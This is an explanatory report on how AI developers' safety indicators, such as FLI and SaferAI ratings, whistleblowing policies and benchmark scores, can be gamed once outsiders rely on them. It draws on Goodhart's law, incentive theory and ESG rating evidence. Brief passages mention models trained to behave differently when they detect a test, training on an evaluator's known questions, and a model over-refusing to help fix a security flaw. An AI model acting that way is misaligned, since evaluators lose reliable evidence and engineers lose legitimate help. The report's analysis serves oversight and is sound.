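# How safety ratings, policies and staff counts are gamed once outsiders rely on them

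## Which signs of safety can outsiders see, and who relies on them?

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Much of what such a company does to prevent harm happens out of public view, including how it tests a model before release, who can stop a launch, and what happens to an engineer who reports a problem. Outsiders judge that work by signs they can see, such as published policies, grades from rating organisations, the size of safety teams and scores on safety tests. Once good signs bring rewards, a company can gain by improving the signs without improving the work. Investors have faced this problem with ratings of companies' social conduct, prosecutors with corporate compliance programs, and car buyers with crash tests.

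Anthropic's whistleblowing policy shows how little an outsider can conclude when a sign improves. A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them from retaliation. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, noted in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that Anthropic had not made its policy public. Based on what it could learn, FLI scored the policy's quality at 4.7 out of 10, with 0 for accessibility, meaning how easily the people it covers could find it. FLI's reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for governance and accountability. Later that month Anthropic published a policy. In the next edition, in July 2026, the quality score rose to 5.7, the accessibility score to 10 and the governance grade to B.

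Yet Anthropic had a policy all along. In its answers to the survey behind the 2025 grades, which FLI printed in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said it had a non-public policy and described whom it protected. Outsiders can't tell, even from FLI's scores, whether Anthropic handles a report any differently now. FLI's overall score matches the plain average of its scores for five parts of a policy, so the new accessibility score would account for about a quarter of a point of the 0.9-point rise. The score for protecting people who investigate reports went from 0 to 10, while the score for protecting disclosure to the media went from 10 to 0. Both changes probably reflect a change of source, since FLI used survey answers the first time and the published text the second, and it enters a 0 wherever it has no information. The governance grade also covers company structure and reporting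 culture, and the panel of reviewers changed between editions, so something other than the policy may have raised the grade.

Four terms make it easier to discuss such cases.

- An **indicator** is something outsiders can observe and use to judge a company's safety: a grade, a policy, a staff count.
- **Safety practice** is what the company does to prevent harm, which the indicator should reflect.
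- **Reliance** means that outsiders base a decision on the indicator, for instance to buy, invest, regulate, punish or take a job.
- **Gaming** means raising an indicator by means that do not improve the practice it stands for.

Gaming need not involve lying. A company that invents test results commits fraud; a company that publishes an old policy to collect points, and changes nothing else, has told the truth throughout. Honest improvement raises the indicator through the practice, as when a company hires independent investigators and its score goes up because they exist. Some acts are hard to place. Publication can itself improve practice, because employees learn that a reporting channel exists and critics can point out its gaps. AIWI, in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), welcomed Anthropic's move for that second reason, while warning that "policies are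 statements – not action". (AIWI is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people at AI companies who want to report risks.)

It takes more evidence to show that a company's practice differs from an indicator than to show that the indicator could be gamed, and more still to show that the company gamed it on purpose. The Anthropic case shows that publication can raise a score, but it is not evidence that the company's practice falls short of its policy or that it published to improve its grade.

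### The signs and the people who produce them

Developers themselves produce most of what outsiders see.

| Indicator | What an outsider sees | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A grade or percentage for each company | Nonprofits and university groups |
| Safety framework | A policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them | The developer |
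| Whistleblowing policy | Rules for reporting concerns and protecting those who do | The developer |
| Staff count | The number or share of employees who work on safety | The developer, in statements and survey answers; sometimes journalists or former staff |
| Test score | Results on safety benchmarks or tests for dangerous capabilities | University groups, nonprofits, external evaluators and the developer |
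| Signed pledge | The company's name under a public commitment | Governments or campaigners write the text; the developer signs |

The first safety frameworks appeared in September 2023, the same year that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Many of the same companies had promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so a company that has signed a pledge has often published a framework too. Signing can also earn credit by itself. FLI's reviewers gave slightly higher marks to some companies with no framework because they had signed relevant commitments.

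An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work. Its results depend on what the developer lets it examine and when, even though they seem the most reliable item in the table. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the public had no evidence of this beyond the company's statement.

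Ratings combine the other indicators into one grade. Researchers were already grading developers in 2023. That year, the British government published 42 recommended practices, and six companies released their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored each policy from 0 to 2 on every practice in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 74% or 75%, and could see from the review that they had lost points mainly because they had not yet published a policy on scaling up their models safely. The reviewers hoped that comparing companies would "encourage a 'race to the top'".

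Four raters have carried this work on:

- **The Future of Life Institute** has graded developers on their whole approach to safety since 2024, using a panel of outside experts.
- **SaferAI**, a French nonprofit, rates safety frameworks alone. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, with results from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third; the study discloses this.
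- **The Foundation Model Transparency Index** comes from researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton and scores companies on how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies and 100 indicators.
- **AI Lab Watch** is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who has not updated it since September 2025. Introducing its current version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information.

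These raters borrow from one another. FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence on them from SaferAI. It also builds on AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. When two raters agree about a company, they may be relying on the same documents.

### How FLI builds its index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026 edition) covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute's staff chose the developers of the most capable models, based mainly on the public leaderboard Arena's rankings on 11 April, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one.

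The staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of it was public, including companies' policies and research papers, the reports they issue with new models, news coverage, and results on safety benchmarks that university groups and nonprofits run. To fill the gaps, FLI sent each company 35 questions about topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and safety teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered; the other four did not. Taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company can gain credit just by answering.

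On 3 June FLI passed the evidence to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain, from A+ (worth 4.3 points) to F (0). FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat a well-written whistleblowing policy as decisive while another looked mainly at how the company had treated its critics. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall one. Each domain counts equally, so the ten indicators of information sharing have the same total weight as the six of risk assessment. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

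Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 points). OpenAI came second with 2.28, which is listed as a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text. Google DeepMind received a C (2.01), Meta a D+ (1.32), and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- each. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

FLI acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so its staff find it hard to tell a company with poor safety from one that merely publishes little. They cannot assess some important practices, such as how much a developer spends on protecting its models from theft. They also cannot check individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". FLI adds that, by focusing on documents, it may undervalue things like safety culture, which leave few written records.

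Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in SaferAI's ratings. Because they took each framework at face value, they may have underrated a company that had good practices but thin documents, or overrated one that made detailed promises but followed through poorly. They write that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits.

Other objections concern the graders and their criteria. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, pointed out that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because their customers add their own safety controls. A skewed panel would make the grades harsher or softer for every company, which is a different fault from gaming.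 But a company that thinks its grade is unfair may feel freer to raise it by changing how it presents its safety practices rather than the practices themselves.

### Who relies on these signs

The clearest evidence of reliance comes from regulators, who rely on developers' safety frameworks. A developer can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which obliges it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Anthropic announced a new framework to comply with the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on 19 December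 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to keep their promises but also to promise little.

Journalists use the ratings heavily. FLI's web page for the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Reuters among the outlets that covered earlier editions. The Independent reported the 2025 ranking and the failing grades for existential safety to general readers, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) did the same for SaferAI's percentages. Few readers of these stories will open the underlying report, so most see little beyond the letter grade or percentage.

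Campaigners use the ratings to press companies for changes. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its appeal, *Call on AI companies*, cited FLI's finding that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policy. OpenAI was the only company that had one, and FLI had just given that policy as one reason for ranking OpenAI second in the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). AIWI has also supported FLI's research on these policies, and both groups wanted companies to publish them.

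One company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which also reported that OpenAI updated its policy after Anthropic published its own and that other companies might feel pressure to do the same. AIWI called Anthropic the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is generous, given that SB 53, which requires large developers to offer staff an anonymous channel for safety concerns, came into force two weeks later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the campaign, the grade, the law or Anthropic's own plans did most to prompt Anthropic to publish.

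The developers take some notice of their grades too. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, but FLI clearly expects companies to care, because its web page lists ways for each one to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these would be demanding, such as restoring a promise to pause development, but a company that already has a whistleblowing policy could publish it with very little effort.

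There is less evidence that customers and investors rely on these signs. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business software buyers, calls the index a useful benchmark of how vendors govern themselves. It advises buyers to ask for test results, incident procedures and reasons for any change in safety commitments, but does not report a purchase that was based on a grade. Jain (2025) reported FLI's grades next to the companies' stock tickers on the investor site Stocktwits, but did not show that anyone traded on them.

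Job applicants may matter more than either. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Insurers would have reason to ask about a developer's safety practices before covering it, but it is unclear how often any of these indicators has affected an insurer's coverage or premiums, or a candidate's decision about a job offer.

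Companies gain little from gaming a rating that few outsiders rely on, and some act as if a poor score does them no harm. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it approached in 2024 agreed to submit a transparency report, compared with only 30% in 2025. The simplest explanation is indifference, but the index also became more demanding in 2025, and some companies may have declined because of the extra work. Participation in FLI's survey has risen. Tegmark says there was almost no interest at the start, and five of nine companies took part in 2026, though xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

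## Why does a measure tell us less once people rely on it?

The idea that relying on a measure can make it less informative dates from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, raised it in 1975 at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Central banks were starting to set targets for the amount of money in the economy because it had risen and fallen with spending and prices in the past. Goodhart warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, Goodhart thought of this as a throwaway remark, but textbooks now call it Goodhart's law.

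Monetary targets failed partly because financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets (McIntyre, 2000). If a central bank restrains one type of deposit, money moves into assets that the official measure leaves out. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the original relationship may be real rather than a coincidence, but that it depends on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Suppose that AI developers with a public whistleblowing policy had fewer accidents in the years before anyone scored such policies. That finding could be true of companies that published for their own reasons and still be a poor guide to the safety of companies that publish to raise their scores.

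Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their programs, reached a broader conclusion in the same decade. The more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says Campbell arguably had the idea before Goodhart.

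Campbell's statement covers damage to the work as well as to the number. Schools in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, paid teaching contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped measuring what the pupils knew, and the pupils lost lesson time. The damage was worse in some American police departments, whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession raised that share.

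The best-known wording appeared in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre traces this version to earlier work by Keith Hoskin. It is catchier than Goodhart's but makes a stronger claim, since it drops the words "tend to". Theorists have tried to work out why some measures lose most of their value under pressure while others lose little.

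### Four ways for a measure to part from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which can occur together. In each, someone pursues a goal they cannot observe directly, such as safe conduct by AI developers, and uses an observable stand-in for it, such as a grade.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Safety example | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors | An investor backs the top-graded developer, whose lead is partly the graders' error | Outsiders select by score |
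| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Models that refuse more requests are usually safer, but the top scorer also refuses to help engineers repair a security flaw | Outsiders select by score |
| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without changing what lay behind it | A regulator sees that careful developers write long safety reports and orders every developer to write one | A regulator intervenes |
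| Adversarial | Someone with other aims acts on the measure | A developer learns which documents a rater counts and publishes them, but its staff work as before | The company responds |

Only the adversarial mechanism depends on a company responding to the measure. A grade can overstate a company's safety even if nobody there tried to raise the grade, so a gap between grade and practice doesn't by itself show that the company gamed the measure.

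In regressional failure, the simplest kind to model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error. Companies with very high scores then tend to have both good practice and favourable errors, so their practice is usually somewhat worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone and suggests a correction using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Suppose errors account for a fifth of the variation in a set of scores, and that practice and errors follow independent bell curves. If a company scores ten points above average, the best guess is then that its practice is eight points above average. The correction makes estimates more accurate on average, but it doesn't show which companies had favourable errors.

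How often very large errors occur also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same sum of goal and error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if enormous errors are common enough (that is, if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. A grade that stops at A+ gives more protection than a count with no upper limit, such as the number of safety papers a company publishes, because it limits how large an error can get.

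Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal failure with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. Someone who uses it to predict storm damage will do well on most days but badly in the worst storms. Causal failure can happen even when the original relationship was understood correctly. A planner who knows exactly where the wind blows may build many windmills there and find that they have slowed it.

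Adversarial failure includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly invented story in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A company can also exploit the other mechanisms on purpose. Leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes, including the Arena rankings that FLI used to choose companies for its index, contain random error. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the concern that a developer could submit many variants of the same model and benefit from whichever scores highest by chance. If ten identical models each receive an independent error from the same bell curve, the highest scorer will on average land about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, and the developer will gain rank without having improved the model.

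### Rewarding only what outsiders can measure

A company's safety practice can get worse even when all the measured work is genuine. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which examines how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts.

In their model, the employer has a noisy measure of some tasks and no measure of others, and the worker decides how to divide their effort. When the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured task pulls effort away from the rest. One of their examples is that linking teachers' pay to test scores in basic skills may raise the scores but leave less attention for curiosity or creative thinking.

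Suppose a developer has 100 hours of safety staff time a week to split between writing safety documents, which outsiders can read, and looking for unfamiliar dangers in its models, work they can't see. Each activity has diminishing returns, and the developer splits the hours in proportion to how much it values each. If it values them equally, each gets 50 hours. If a rating then makes the documents three times as valuable to the developer, they get 75 hours and the search for dangers gets 25. The documents may be accurate and better than before, but the developer is half as likely to be looking when something unexpected turns up.

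FLI cannot see what developers spend on protecting their models from theft, so its grades give a company some reason to move staff from security to work that earns points. This is a prediction based on incentives, and showing that a company had moved staff for this reason would require evidence from inside the company.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak rewards are sometimes better than strong ones. A flat salary can be best when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker would put reasonable effort into both it and the measured task without a bonus. But rewarding the measured task helps the unmeasured one too if work on the first makes the second easier. For example, a developer that builds good tools for a test it must publish may find it easier to run other tests that nobody asked for, and rewarding the published test would then improve both.

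It is hard to say whether such a shift of effort counts as gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz's list of seven responses to high-stakes school tests: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of testing want the first three. Reallocation, the response the multitask model describes, falls between honest effort and cheating. A company that moves staff onto the graded part of its safety work can raise its grade while its safety practice as a whole declines. This fits the report's definition of gaming if the grade stands for everything the company does to prevent harm, but if it stands only for the quality of the documents, the company has earned the grade.

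### When some companies are better at gaming than others

A measure can stay informative even when people try to look good on it. In the standard economic theory of signalling, stronger candidates find it easier to send a strong signal. Everyone may try to impress, but the best candidates still send the strongest signals, so an observer who understands the situation can work out how good each one is.

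*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that this reasoning fails when people also differ in how easily they can game the signal. Each person in its model has a "natural action", which is what they would do with no one to impress, and a "gaming ability", which determines how easily they can push the action higher. Observers see only the final action, so they can't tell whether a high one comes from a high natural action or from skill at gaming. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability from the final action and less about the natural action.

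Their later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), explains that gaming ability includes more than skill. A website may rise in the search rankings because its owner knows how search engines work, has money to spend or cares more about its rank. For an AI developer, gaming ability might include staff who know the raters' criteria, a large communications budget or a willingness to publish promises that its engineers have not agreed to keep.

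The following simplified example uses invented numbers and a formula adapted from that paper:

score = quality + *s* × gaming ability

Here *s* is the weight that outsiders put on the score, which rises as more decisions, or more important ones, depend on it. Suppose quality and gaming ability are independent across companies, with variances (a measure of spread) of 1 and 0.25. Multiplying gaming ability by *s* multiplies its variance by *s*², so the total variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25*s*². The share that comes from quality is 1/(1 + 0.25*s*²).

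Two hypothetical companies illustrate the effect. One is careful, with quality one point above average and average gaming ability. The other is good at presentation, with average quality and gaming ability half a point (one standard deviation) above average.

| Weight on the score (*s*) | Share of score variation due to quality | Careful company's score | Presentable company's score |
|---|---|---|---|
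| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | 2 |

(Scores are points above the average of a group with no gaming.)

Each company's quality is the same in every row. At *s* = 2 an outsider cannot tell the two companies apart, and at *s* = 4 the outsider prefers the worse one.

Now suppose that every company has the same gaming ability. All the scores rise by the same amount, so the careful company stays one point ahead and the ranking is as informative as it would be without gaming. The inflated scores would still mislead anyone who read them as absolute levels, such as a regulator who exempted every company above a fixed mark. But for outsiders who only want to know which of several developers is safest, how unevenly companies game the scores matters more than how much they do it.

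How well scores track quality depends heavily on the assumption that quality and gaming ability are independent. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that students with good schooling also get more help preparing for tests, but that online sellers who buy fake reviews sell worse products. In the example above with *s* = 2, the squared correlation between scores and quality is 50%, as shown in the table. It rises to 75% if quality and gaming ability have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 25% if their correlation is −0.5. Among AI developers, the correlation could be positive or negative. The largest companies can afford both good testers and good policy writers, while a company that skimps on testing has more to gain from a reassuring document.

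*Muddled Information* also finds that an action can become less informative to the people who already relied on it when more observers start to watch it. If a regulator began to use a safety grade that only job applicants had used before, companies would have more reason to raise the grade, and the applicants would learn less from it.

One test of the theory in real data went against its main prediction. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same exam either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students widened when the stakes were high, which suggests that richer families paid for preparation. Yet high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at university. Frankel and Kartik's model allows for this, because the ability to prepare for a test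 may itself help at university, and an observer who cares about that ability can learn more from high-stakes scores. This offers less reassurance about AI safety, because the ability to write documents that impress raters probably does little to stop a dangerous model from causing harm.

Making a score harder to game often helps, but it also makes people trust the score more, which increases the reward for gaming whatever weakness remains. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how the score is used. When the score is used to set a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, a partial improvement increases gaming if most of the variation in the score was gameable to begin with. When it is used only to allocate a fixed number of places by rank, an improvement always reduces average gaming. By that logic, an insurer that used a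 safety score to set premiums would need to be more careful about partly improved scores than a government choosing the three best-ranked suppliers. Frankel and Kartik advise raters to put less weight on data that people can manipulate, and this advice matters for the choice of indicators.

### When a score can reward real work

Frankel and Kartik treat all effort to raise a score as gaming. But a rater wants companies to respond to the score by becoming safer. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when a scoring rule can achieve this.

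They explain the idea with a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores and has to decide how much each counts. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each score, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds three points to the homework alone. The student then gains more from cheating than from studying if only the test counts, and more from copying if only the homework counts.

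Counting both scores can make study the best choice, even though it is the slower way to raise either score alone. If the two scores have equal weight, an hour of study adds two points to the average, while an hour of cheating or copying adds one and a half. To match the effect of one hour of study on both scores, the student would need two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying, or an hour and twenty minutes in total.

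Now suppose that cheating and copying each add five points an hour. The student can match the gains from an hour of study by spending 24 minutes on each, then use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the scores further. No choice of weights or more complicated formula will make this student study, as long as doing better on both scores never counts against the student.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same condition holds in general. A scoring rule can induce the desired effort if and only if people cannot replace that effort with a smaller amount of something else without lowering any score. If any reasonable rule works, a weighted sum of the scores works too. Whether such a rule exists does not depend on how much time or money the person has, although the right weights may.

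This helps to explain why a rater might combine several indicators that are each easy to game. Real testing of a model before release should improve the developer's published risk report and the results an external evaluator gets. Good writing improves only the report, and training the model on the evaluator's known questions improves only the results. Counting both might therefore make real testing the easiest way to get a good grade, provided the two shortcuts together take more effort than the testing. An extra indicator adds little protection if the same shortcut also improves it. For example, a company's communications team could probably improve a safety policy, a transparency report and survey answers at the same time.

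The result also assumes that the rater knows how much each kind of effort raises each score, and that the person being scored responds perfectly to the rule. AI safety raters are far from knowing this about the companies they grade. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops some of these assumptions. It considers people who may not fully understand the rule or the effects of their own actions, and who pass or fail instead of receiving a score. They work only until they are reasonably likely to pass. A company that wants to satisfy a legal requirement for a safety framework is in a similar position, because it needs an acceptable framework and the law may give it no reason to write a better one.

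Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that raters can prevent gaming by keeping their criteria secret, because information leaks out as people observe the decisions and secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), are more optimistic about secret tests of AI models, though their results also show that leaks erode the benefit.

They analyze a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants the developer's model to do well on all the many tasks that matter to society, including aspects of safety, but each side knows only some of those tasks. The developer cares only about its score. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tests and award points, and the developer then decides what kind of model to build.

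The evaluator cannot guarantee this if it publishes a fixed set of tests that omits some tasks. The developer will build whatever model scores best on those tests, and Truong and colleagues prove that there will always be circumstances in which a different model would have served society better. This can happen even when the developer has never seen the exact questions, because knowing what kinds of task the tests cover is enough to make it neglect the others, as happens to unmeasured work in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

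Suppose instead that the evaluator picks a task at random from a private collection. The developer has to prepare for anything it believes the evaluator might ask, which may include dangers only the developer knows about. The closer this belief is to what matters, the closer the developer comes to building the best model for society. The method therefore depends on the evaluator's reputation. If a developer expects only familiar questions about dangerous chemicals, it has no more reason than before to study how its model behaves when it works on its own.

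Each round of testing also shows the developer more of the collection. In the case that Truong and colleagues analyse, the upper limit on the harm from this learning is proportional to *n*/(*n* + *N*), where *n* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *N* is the total number. With 400 tasks and ten revealed each month, the limit reaches 23% of its maximum after a year and 50% after 40 months. Revealing fewer tasks each month slows this learning but makes each score noisier, because it is based on a smaller sample. To stop the decline, the evaluator has to keep finding and filling gaps in its tests faster than the developer learns, for example by using audits or reports of failures that the tests missed.

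Truong and colleagues checked these predictions in a simulation. They used the results of 48 AI test-takers on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, to estimate eight underlying skills, and then simulated an evaluator that knew of only four. Over 200 rounds, the simulated developer drifted further from what society wanted if the evaluator never updated its tests, but the drift peaked and then shrank if it did. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say describes many real benchmarks.

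The simulated developer follows the model's assumptions by design, so the simulation can't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind would react to a private test. The model also assumes that the evaluator measures performance correctly, and it leaves out developers that fake results or train an AI model to behave differently when it detects a test. Private tests also prevent outsiders from examining the questions behind a score, so they have to trust the evaluator much as they would otherwise have to trust the company.

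## What happened when investors relied on ESG ratings?

Economists can test these ideas on ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. Commercial raters have sold these scores to investors for about two decades and cover thousands of companies. Researchers can see how scores change when investors start to rely on them more, and compare them with separate records of pollution and scandal.

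*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) describes the formula that Sustainalytics, one of the largest raters, used until late 2019. Sustainalytics gave each company a raw score from 0 to 100 on each of dozens of criteria, such as carbon intensity or a policy on money laundering. It then multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. A company's weights totaled 100%, but Sustainalytics could shift them between criteria from one month to the next. The table shows five of the more than 60 criteria for one unnamed company in September and October 2011.

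| Criterion | Weight | Raw score | Points added to the overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes to improve suppliers' environmental performance | 1% → 2% | 0 → 25 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Other programmes to reduce environmental impacts | 1% → 1.5% | 25 → 50 | 0.25 → 0.75 |
| Programmes and targets to reduce water use | 2% → 2% | 25 → 100 | 0.5 → 2 |
| Programmes for sustainable fisheries | 2% → 1% | 25 → 50 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
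| Carbon intensity | 1% → 0.5% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Before publishing a rating, Sustainalytics sent the company a draft and asked for feedback and new information. Its head of ESG research, Simon MacMahon, wrote that the feedback did not always change the rating, but that some people at the companies "forcefully argue for their point of view".

Assets in European sustainable funds grew from €112 billion in 2010 to €1.2 trillion in 2020. In the United States, fund managers with an ESG mandate seem to have followed one rater, MSCI. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) compares five major ratings and finds that only MSCI's explains what these funds held. After MSCI downgraded a company, the funds sold its shares over a period of up to two years, and within a year the shares had returned 2.37% less than expected.

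A change in ESG ratings can move a company's share price even when its conduct stays the same. In 2019 Sustainalytics changed its method, which raised some ratings and lowered others overnight. *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance* (Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, 2022) found that small private investors reacted to the new ratings, while mutual funds did not. Some companies whose share prices fell responded by buying back their own shares.

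### Scores that rose when they began to count

Cornaggia and Cornaggia asked whether a company's raw score on a criterion goes up when Sustainalytics gives that criterion more weight. They used monthly data on 300 companies from August 2009 to September 2019, nearly 1.8 million scores in all. A simple comparison could mislead, because scores drifted upwards over the decade anyway. They therefore used fixed effects, a statistical method that removes whatever the members of a group have in common:

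- Firm-criteria effects remove a company's usual standing on a criterion, such as a long record of low emissions.
- Firm-month effects remove anything that moved all of a company's scores in the same month.
- Criteria-month effects remove trends that reached every company at once, such as a general push for diverse boards.

After these adjustments, a one-percentage-point increase in a criterion's weight was associated with a 0.90-point increase in the raw score in the same month. That is about 14% of the 6.56 points that Cornaggia and Cornaggia call a typical change. Scores did not fall when Sustainalytics reduced a weight. This difference would make sense if companies wrote a policy when it started to earn points and then kept it.

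The average rise of 0.90 points reflects a few large jumps among many scores that did not change. If every rise were 25 points, like several in the table, about one score in 28 would have risen. Because the criterion has a weight of 2.5%, the average rise adds only about 0.02 points out of 100 to the overall rating, and a 25-point rise adds about 0.6.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.7 points. It is positive in ten of the eleven calendar years but statistically significant in only five, and the result for governance criteria alone could easily be chance. It is also unclear how long the gain lasts, and the evidence for a lasting gain is weaker than the evidence for a jump. The calculation includes the criterion's weight one month earlier and one month later, with coefficients of −0.38 and −0.44. Neither differs clearly from zero, but if the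 weight rises and stays up, together they almost cancel the 0.90-point estimate.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia found no evidence that companies earned the higher scores by behaving better. They isolated the part of each raw score that the weight predicts, and checked whether it predicted fewer damaging incidents over the next 12 months. The incident data came from RepRisk, a company that collects news reports of corporate misconduct. They found no relationship for environmental, social or governance incidents, even after counting severe, novel or widely reported ones more heavily.

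They then looked at US government data on the toxic chemicals that companies release, recycle, treat or transfer. Across all environmental criteria, the weight-driven part of the score predicted no meaningful change for up to two years. When they kept only the criteria that measure performance, they found slightly less off-site treatment and transfer two years later, but the largest effect was about 0.005 standard deviations.

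These tests can miss real improvements. A company that starts to monitor its suppliers properly may get just as many bad headlines the following year, and it may handle no toxic chemicals at all. The speed of the response is harder to explain by real improvement, since few companies could cut staff turnover or carbon emissions within a month of a change in weights.

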